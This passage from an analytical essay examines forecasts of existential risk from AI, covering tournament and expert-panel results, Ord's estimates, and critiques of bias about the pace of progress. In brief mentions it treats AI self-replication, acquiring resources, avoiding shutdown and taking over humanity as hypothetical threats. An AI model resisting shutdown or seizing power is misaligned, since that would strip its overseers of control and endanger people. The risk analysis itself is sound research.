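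Reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that everybody shares. If most participants underestimate how fast AI will progress, the best scores go to those who predict that the others will do so. Participants with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the highest reciprocal scores, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasting together.

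In the tournament, a global catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global catastrophe** | | | |
| From AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| From AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| From nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
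| From any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| **Extinction** | | | |
| From AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| From AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| From nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| From any cause, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought that nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, three times the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war. AI's place in the ranking therefore depends on who is forecasting and on whether they are asked about catastrophe or extinction.

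Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. Ord's estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics is about 300 times their extinction estimate, although he counts outcomes besides extinction and looks about twenty years further ahead. The institute left pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about them in a later survey.

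AI accounts for about 1% of the superforecasters' estimated total risk of global catastrophe by 2030, 19% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. Its share of their estimated extinction risk rises from 1% to 10% to 38% over the same dates. These shares are approximate because they are ratios of medians, but they are consistent with the window effect, since superforecasters thought advanced AI was unlikely to arrive before 2030.

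*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports that experts as a whole put the risk by 2100 at 20% for global catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Dividing the AI experts' figures by these totals gives AI a share of about 60% for catastrophe and 50% for extinction. These shares combine answers from different groups, since the totals come from all experts but only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. Later in the interview, Karger, the institute's research director, says he thinks 6% and 1% were the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI, but those are their totals for all causes.

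### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The table includes only people who answered this later survey, so its first row differs slightly from the earlier figures.

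| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 raises the superforecasters' risk estimate by a factor of more than four and the experts' by a factor of three. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and still six times with it, and the difference grows from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AGI would be by 2100, not whether it will exist by 2070.

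Even the fourfold increase may overstate the effect of supposing AGI. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the later survey, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" without specifying a cause. Superforecasters as a whole had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. If some respondents answered about all causes, part of the increase came from the change in wording.

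Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' risk estimate but barely changes the experts'. Superforecasters seem to think much of the danger would come long after AGI arrives.

### The forecasts about pace

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

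| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four mistakes are correlated, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to make all of them. They are still large, especially the one about the olympiad result, which superforecasters had given a 1-in-40 chance.

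By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times.

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about the first and more wrong about the second. A rule such as "forecasters underestimate technology, so assume faster progress" would have improved the AI forecasts and made the other two worse.

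Even within AI, forecasters may not always err in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress.

#### Simple rules and short-run accuracy

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence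 that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

A forecaster's overall score can hide large errors about AI. A forecaster who predicted no change would have been right about most of the unlikely disasters but completely wrong about the AI benchmarks. The success of simple extrapolation is also of limited help in estimating existential risk, because human extinction has never happened and so there is no past trend to extrapolate.

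The institute then checked whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither group's short-run record is therefore enough to justify its estimate of extinction risk.

Views on pace and risk may still be related. The accuracy scores cover bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so we can't tell from them whether the people who foresaw fast AI progress were also the people most worried about AI. As a group, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the fast progress that occurred and also gave higher risk estimates, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence of a link.

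Some evidence suggests that expectations about pace and estimates of risk are not closely linked. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If their concern came mainly from expecting unusually fast progress, their short-run forecasts would probably be extreme too.

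#### How far a correction could go

The superforecasters later indicated that if they had learned in 2022 that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 would have risen from 0.225% to about 1%. That is still half the estimate AI experts gave without assuming that AGI would arrive. The superforecasters would presumably have been more worried by AGI in 2030 than in 2069, but they didn't give separate estimates for different arrival dates.

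A correction of that size could still change the ranking of hazards. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe, which would have to rise only by a factor of 1.9 to exceed their estimate for nuclear war. If the fourfold increase for extinction also applied to catastrophes, the estimate for AI would reach about 9.5%, or nearly 60% of the total if the other risks stayed the same. This is a guess, because the institute asked the conditional question only about extinction.

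Four surprising results in AI show that models got better at exams sooner than expected, but they don't justify treating AGI by 2070 as certain. In biology, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The tournament forecasters might likewise have been wrong about benchmarks without being as wrong about when AI could replace human labour.

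The conditional risk is even harder to check. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in October 2026, argues that such probabilities don't come from any validated method. Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable, so he doesn't object to forecasting in general. Nothing in the accuracy study answers his objection to the extinction estimates.

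### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. Eleven participants were sceptical about the danger, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about it. All of the concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of their disagreement is weak evidence of how much people disagree in general.

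The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and also a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates changed so little.

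#### Questions that might settle it

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their minds the most. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the crux most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

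Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimated probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if the finding had not occurred by 2030.

Most of the concerned group's other strong cruxes were about research on giving AI systems the right goals. Another was a war between major powers, which Karger suggests might matter because it would speed up investment in AI. Sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its capabilities, were not strong cruxes for either side.

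Disagreement about how fast AI would progress up to 2030 therefore seems to explain little of the gap. But any single question would probably have scored low on this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

#### When AI becomes more powerful than people

The groups nearly agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The project defined it as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of its arrival by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%. Dividing the risk estimates by these figures gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost none of the gap comes from the probability of arrival by 2100. (The groups might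 still have expected different dates within the century.)

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Participants estimated the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics expected that AI's lack of physical abilities would hold it back, or that many less common tasks would still need people.

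Differing expectations about when AI will be able to do most intellectual work explain very little of the disagreement, but expectations about how long it will then take to become able to overpower humanity may explain a lot. The institute lists four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities, whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. It did not work out how much of the gap each accounts for.

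The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Karger concludes that the groups disagree largely about when AI will be dangerous. Timing explains part of the pattern, but the question also counted less severe outcomes, such as the loss of half the world's population or a large fall in well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, far more than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must expect most of those bad outcomes to come later than an even spread implies, or to be less severe than existential catastrophe.

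The sceptics also tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption applies to all kinds of change, not only AI, and it makes any rapid extinction look unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Better forecasts of benchmark scores would not show which starting point to use.

### Did risk estimates move with the pace?

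The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has been answering questions since mid-2025, so its answers could in principle show whether members who change their minds about pace also change their minds about risk.

The forecasters came to expect more from AI. In 2025, and again nine months later, they used the Technological Richter Scale to predict AI's impact by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecasts little. The scale measures importance as well as speed, so these forecasts are only indirect evidence of how fast people expected AI to progress.

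The panel may also still be underestimating AI progress. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Risk estimates can't be tracked over time in the same way, because the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have asked the panel about global catastrophe before May and June 2026. But its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The table compares these answers with those from 2022, which used the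 same threshold for catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity.

| AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts gave a slightly lower risk by 2100 than the tournament's AI experts had given without that assumption. This comparison shows no sign that four years of surprisingly fast progress made experts as a whole more worried about a catastrophe this century. But the two surveys asked different people, and that matters a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation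 in the panel's forecasts.

In the 2026 survey, rapid progress multiplies the estimated AI risk by about 12 for the period ending in 2030, and by 5 for the periods ending in 2050 and 2100. In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

The experts also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and their median under rapid progress was 15%. The institute calculated AI's share of the risk separately for each expert. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. This is the most direct evidence so far that faster AI progress raises AI's share of estimated risk, at least for catastrophes on this scale.

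These answers also allow a rough estimate of the non-AI risks. Under rapid progress, subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves 5 percentage points. Under slow progress, a 2% AI risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. Medians don't strictly combine like this, but the result suggests that the experts kept the non-AI risks about the same in both scenarios. That is questionable if rapid AI progress also speeds up biotechnology and weapons research. Some experts may have counted the extra danger as AI risk, since those who gave AI a large share said that it was becoming entangled with every route to catastrophe.

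If the other risks stayed fixed at 5 percentage points, a forecaster who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, and assigned the remaining probability to slow progress, would raise their estimate of AI risk by 2100 from 3.6% to 5.2%. AI's share of the total risk would rise from about 42% to 51%. This change is noticeable but well within the range of disagreement among experts.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected to an earlier set of the panel's scenarios because even the slowest assumed extremely rapid progress. If the same is true of the 2026 scenarios, a world in which AI barely improves might carry less risk than the slow-progress figures suggest.

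Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that a conditional forecast isn't a causal one. An expert who imagines rapid progress by 2030 may also imagine a fierce race between companies or countries, and so estimate a higher risk than speed alone would cause. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

Some newer projects forecast smaller disasters, so researchers will learn sooner whether the forecasts were right. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of a disaster of the largest size by 2050 at 8.5% from all causes and less than 5% from AI.

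The LEAP panel also forecast an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, so the superforecasters were more worried on this question. If such an event does happen by 2050, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Forecasters who get these questions right will have a track record of predicting harm from AI, which they could not get from the 2022 benchmark questions.

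## The dispute over which way the baseline is biased

Forecasters usually take their baseline either from people who study existential risk or from people with good records on short-run questions. Some critics say the risk researchers overestimate the pace of technological progress, which would inflate AI's share of the total risk, while others say the short-run forecasters underestimate it, which would deflate that share. Both criticisms could be right, because they concern different groups. But many of the critics' arguments are only partly about pace, and some would at most show a mistake about the conditional risk or about the other hazards.

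### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise their own field in *Democratising Risk*. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call the field's dominant outlook the *techno-utopian approach*. Its followers value the prospect of humans becoming something more than human, want as much total well-being as possible, and give the far future enormous weight. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe.

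Of Cremer and Kemp's objections, the one most directly about pace is that the field leans towards *technological determinism*, the belief that inventions arrive more or less whatever people decide. They cite Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development stops altogether, and the view that military and economic competition forces states to build whatever gives them an advantage. As a counterexample, they point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and that a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed research on such techniques.

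If the field is too deterministic, it overestimates the probability that advanced AI will arrive, because it ignores the chance that people choose not to build it. Suppose governments had a 30% chance of preventing advanced AI for a century and Ord had ignored this. His estimate of AI risk should then be 7%, not 10%, and AI's share of existential risk would fall from 53% to 44%.

But Ord gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, which leaves a large chance that people will fail or refuse to build it by then. Weather weapons are also a poor guide to AI, since no large industry depended on them.

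In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp make the narrower and harder-to-answer point that existential risk researchers who are unwilling to stop or delay AI are often willing to stop or delay dangerous biological research. A forecaster who expects restraint in biology but not in AI will give AI a larger share of the total risk than one who treats the two alike. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as the greater profits from AI, but Cremer and Kemp had not yet seen a convincing argument for it.

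#### One hazard at a time

Cremer and Kemp also object to assessing hazards separately. Climate scientists usually treat risk as a combination of the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. A list of separate hazards can miss disasters that involve several at once. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The spraying may pose no direct catastrophic threat, but if a nuclear war stopped it for a long time, temperatures would rise very quickly.

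They think this method favours AI because nobody can yet rule out speculative stories in which AI kills everyone, whereas extensive data limits what anyone can claim about climate change. They warn that a field that looks for a single hazard able to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Ord himself says the case for AI risk is more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book.

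If Cremer and Kemp are right, the estimates for the other hazards are too low because they omit indirect effects, and the estimate of conditional risk from AI may be too high. This objection has little to do with when AI arrives.

They don't say how large the indirect effects are. To bring AI's share of the total risk down from 53% to 40%, climate change would have to add 6 percentage points to Ord's total, about sixty times his estimate for it. Counting indirect effects could also raise AI's share, if AI makes wars and pandemics more likely. A shortage of data makes an estimate less certain but doesn't show that the true risk is low.

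### Fodor's reassessment of *The Precipice*

James Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, argues that Ord dramatically overestimates the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Part of his case is about the pace of AI progress. AI researchers had wildly inflated expectations in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s, and Fodor doubts that their training helps them predict when machines will outdo people at philosophy or political leadership. He also thought that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, had limits that only substantially new ideas could overcome.

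However, when Fodor quantifies his doubts, he gives advanced AI the same chance of arriving this century as Ord does. The table also includes a reader who replied to the review online.

| | Ord | Fodor | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives within a century | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Existential catastrophe, if it arrives | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Existential risk from AI | 10% | 0.05% | 8% |

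The entire 200-fold difference between Ord's and Fodor's estimates comes from the conditional risk. Fodor puts that risk at 0.1% by giving a one-in-ten chance to each of three steps: that the AI becomes powerful enough to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it then either kills everyone or keeps control permanently. He doubts that intelligence alone brings power, noting that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation and rose by taking over existing institutions.

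His estimate for engineered pandemics multiplies five probabilities. He gives a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible at all, a 10% chance that the technology to make it will exist within the century, and a 20% chance that somebody makes and releases it. He gives 10% each for the failure of public health measures and of medicine. The result is 2 in a million, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. Only the second probability concerns the pace of technological progress, and raising it to 100% would bring the estimate to 1 in 50,000.

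Multiplying a long chain of small probabilities gives too low an answer if the steps are linked. A world in which every major government had failed to contain an outbreak would probably also struggle to produce a vaccine in time. Similarly, an AI with the ability and a reason to take over would probably keep control. The reader put the chance of this last step at 99%, and that change alone would raise Fodor's AI estimate from 0.05% to 0.5%.

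The evidence on pace since 2020 has mostly gone against Fodor. He had stressed that AI did well at games with a clear score, which most real tasks lack. The reader was willing to bet that within five years AI would work well without a clear measure of success, and considered the matter settled when ChatGPT appeared. Fodor criticises Ord's reliance on a survey of AI researchers, as do Cremer and Kemp, but in later surveys the date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2042. The newer estimate could be wrong too, but it gives no reason to think that Ord's baseline was too fast.

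How much Fodor's estimates change AI's share of total risk depends on risks he didn't review. If his two estimates replace Ord's and the rest of the table stays the same, AI's share falls below 1%. Nearly all the remaining risk then comes from Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" human-made risks, which are at least as speculative as AI. If Ord's estimates for those were also 200 times too high, AI's share would be about 13%, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage would each have about 25%.

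Scepticism about a hazard other than AI can raise AI's share of the total risk. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that *The Precipice* gives too little support for its estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. If the risk from engineered pandemics were negligible and Ord's other estimates were right, AI would account for 64% of the total.

### What selection can and can't show

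People who already expect technology to transform the world are more likely to go into existential risk research. Cremer and Kemp describe a field concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area that gets much of its money from technology billionaires. They add that its moral outlook is unusual even among philosophers. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

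This kind of selection could bias the arrival date, the conditional risk or both, but it doesn't show that either is wrong. Cremer and Kemp accept that we can't tell whether the field's philosophical views are correct from the fact that it is unrepresentative, and the same is true of its forecasts.

Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments that advanced AI will arrive soon, and the 100 who find them convincing go to work in the field. A survey of the field will then find near-universal agreement. The evidential value of that agreement depends on how likely it would be if AI were in fact coming soon, compared with how likely it would be if AI were coming late:

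$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{late}\mid\text{agreement})}=\frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{soon})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{late})}$$

If the field would agree in either case, the last fraction is 1 and the agreement is not evidence. Someone who raised their estimate because of the agreement should return to their earlier estimate, but has no reason to go lower. Going lower would require knowing why the other 900 people were unconvinced. Most of them have little reason to write about the subject, so the published debate probably understates how many people considered the arguments and rejected them.

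Selection is also hard to separate from expertise. For example, most volcanologists think volcanoes are worth studying, but they also know more about eruptions than other people do.

Stronger evidence of bias would come from the forecasting records of people with a similar outlook. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) quotes Dan Luu's review of futurists' predictions. Luu found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did badly, whether the idea was environmental doom, the supreme importance of faster computer chips or near-infinite wealth from economic growth. People who knew a subject deeply and learned from their mistakes did better. This is a reason for caution about sweeping views of technology, including pessimistic ones.

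Sempere also points out that observers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in particular, failed to foresee the rise of large language models, even though the institute had worried about AI for years. They were wrong about what kind of AI would come, which matters most for the conditional risk. Ord explains in his 2024 talk that the classic takeover scenario involved systems that pursue goals by taking actions. It doesn't directly apply to language models, which aren't inherently agents, although people can build agents out of them.

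Another check is to ask AI researchers, most of whom presumably did not choose their career because they feared extinction. Their median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5% in 2023, about half of Ord's estimate, and 10% in 2024, about the same as his. This suggests that his figure isn't simply the result of worried people choosing to study risk. It doesn't rule out that people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter either field, which could lead AI researchers and risk researchers to the same mistaken date for the arrival of advanced AI.

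Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to bring in people with different backgrounds and values, partly because research on group problem-solving suggests that a diverse group can be more accurate than a uniform group of better individuals. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but not if the newcomers all share an error of their own, such as assuming that the future will look much like the present.

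*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. If so, more facts about AI may not settle the dispute, and choosing forecasters by their view of history largely determines the forecast. This applies equally to a panel of people who think the world usually changes slowly.

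### Forecasters adapted to stagnation

Superforecasters earn their status by being right about questions that resolve within a few years, when most things change little. Sempere suggests that this may teach them habits that work over short periods but serve them badly over decades, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think. He adds that the world has been in a period of comparative technological stagnation, and that forecasters may have adapted to it as start-ups adapted to low interest rates.

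If he is right, the most obvious effect is that forecasters used to slow change will expect advanced AI too late. They may also underestimate the risk once it arrives, because people who have only known slow change may assume there will always be time to notice a problem and fix it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project thought powerful AI very likely this century but an existential catastrophe very unlikely, so any status quo bias they had affected their views about what happens after AI arrives.

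Sempere offers the stagnation argument as a possibility and gives no measurements to support it. Forecasters who habitually expect too little change should underestimate every technology. The tournament's participants underestimated AI but overestimated clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so this habit can't be the whole explanation. Slow progress in the past also doesn't prove that people are wrong to expect it to continue.

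#### The forecaster who always says zero

Status quo bias can also make a forecaster's record look better than it should. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. One person correctly forecasts 2% every year and another forecasts zero. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

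| | Forecasts 2% | Forecasts 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a quiet year | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Penalty for the year of the catastrophe | 0.9604 | 1 |
| Total after 20 quiet years | 0.008 | 0 |
| Total if the catastrophe comes in year 50 | 0.98 | 1 |

There is a 67% chance that the first twenty years will pass without a catastrophe and that the less accurate forecaster will have the better record. The more accurate forecaster will score better only if a catastrophe happens, and if that catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be alive to compare the forecasts.

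The yearly penalty is small, though, and would rarely decide who becomes a superforecaster, because performance on ordinary questions matters far more. The example shows that a good record is weak evidence of accuracy on rare events, but not that good forecasters usually underestimate them. If they do, their estimates for pandemics and nuclear war are probably too low too, so correcting all the estimates might not change AI's share of the total risk much.

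Rewards could create a further bias towards the status quo. Sempere gives the example of a prize for predicting whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. If it does, the prize will be worth very little to the winner, so forecasters have an incentive to answer no. The 2022 tournament largely avoided this through reciprocal scoring.

#### Two groups of good forecasters

Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he describes as relatively bullish on transformative technological change from AI. He says the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its existential risk survey were more bearish. An organisation that asks what good forecasters think can therefore get quite different answers depending on which forecasters it asks.

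The contrast shows that skill at short-run questions doesn't determine a person's view of AI, but not that the institute's forecasters were the biased ones. Samotsvety, like the field of existential risk, may have attracted people who already shared an outlook.

Long-run records can't yet show which group to trust. The research programme that led to superforecasting began only in 2010, according to Sempere. Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research on expert prediction, wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier work fell towards chance within five years. A 2023 paper found that experts' forecasts 25 years ahead had a respectable Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. But it covered slow-moving variables, for which predicting little change works best.

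#### Extrapolating from what AI can do

A forecaster can underestimate the pace of AI progress without being generally biased towards the status quo. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from present performance is often reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But it works badly for tasks that AI can't do at all, which is where most of the future economic gains should come from. So forecasters who rely narrowly on extrapolation are likely to greatly underestimate the pace and impact of AI.

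If this is right, the estimated arrival date is too late, and forecasters may also be missing dangers from abilities that no system has yet shown. Nobody has a trend to check for such abilities, so the argument indicates the direction of the bias but not its size. It also fits poorly with the success of simple extrapolation in the tournament.

Extrapolation can overestimate progress too. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) uses METR's time horizons, but fits an S-shaped curve to them instead of an exponential:

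$$h=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)$$

Here h is the time horizon of a model released on date d, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, slowly at first, then almost in a straight line, then slowly again. The ceiling on the horizon is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the rise is and when it happens. The paper places recent progress on the nearly straight part of the curve but doesn't claim that a plateau is certain.

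An S-curve and an exponential look almost the same until growth slows, so a few measurements aren't enough to distinguish them reliably. The paper appeared at the start of February 2026. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was four times its figure for GPT-5 half a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, even allowing for METR's wide margin of error.

Ord suggested in early 2024 that because language models learn from human writing, they may quickly reach human ability and then plateau near it unless developers find other ways to train them. AI systems have since beaten human experts on at least one research problem, but his argument still separates two speeds that forecasters often conflate. The speed of progress up to human level mainly affects the arrival date, while the speed beyond it affects how much warning people get, and therefore the conditional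 risk.

### One mistake about several technologies

Some of these arguments, such as the dispute over METR's curve, are only about AI. The arguments about determinism and adaptation to stagnation concern technology in general, so a forecaster who is wrong about either will probably misjudge biotechnology and future weapons as well as AI.

Progress in one field can also speed up another. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins. AlphaFold, an AI system made by DeepMind, has since produced structures for 200 million. Ord thinks speeding up biology this much may create new risks faster and leave less time to respond to them. Someone who underestimated progress in AI could therefore underestimate progress in biology too, even if they correctly predicted what biologists would achieve without AI.

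The effect on AI's share depends on how widely the mistake applies. The table shows adjusted versions of Ord's rounded estimates, in percentage points, assuming that each technology's risk is proportional to its chance of arriving.

| Correction | AI | Other new technology | Remaining hazards | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 19 | 53% |
| Advanced AI is half as likely to arrive | 5 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 14 | 36% |
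| All new technology is half as likely to arrive | 5 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 52% |
| Advanced AI is certain to arrive | 20 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 29 | 69% |
| Advanced AI is certain, and other new technology is twice as risky | 20 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 38 | 53% |

If the baseline is too fast for every new technology, the total risk is about half Ord's estimate, but AI's share hardly changes. If it is too fast only for AI, the total falls by about a quarter and AI's share drops to 36%. Halving the conditional risk from AI would also reduce its share to 36%, so critics who disagree about pace can still agree on a lower share.

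Forecasters can also make opposite mistakes about different technologies. A forecaster who expected too little progress in AI and too much in biotechnology would greatly underestimate AI's share of existential risk, since correcting either mistake would raise it.

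## Correcting the baseline with past frequencies

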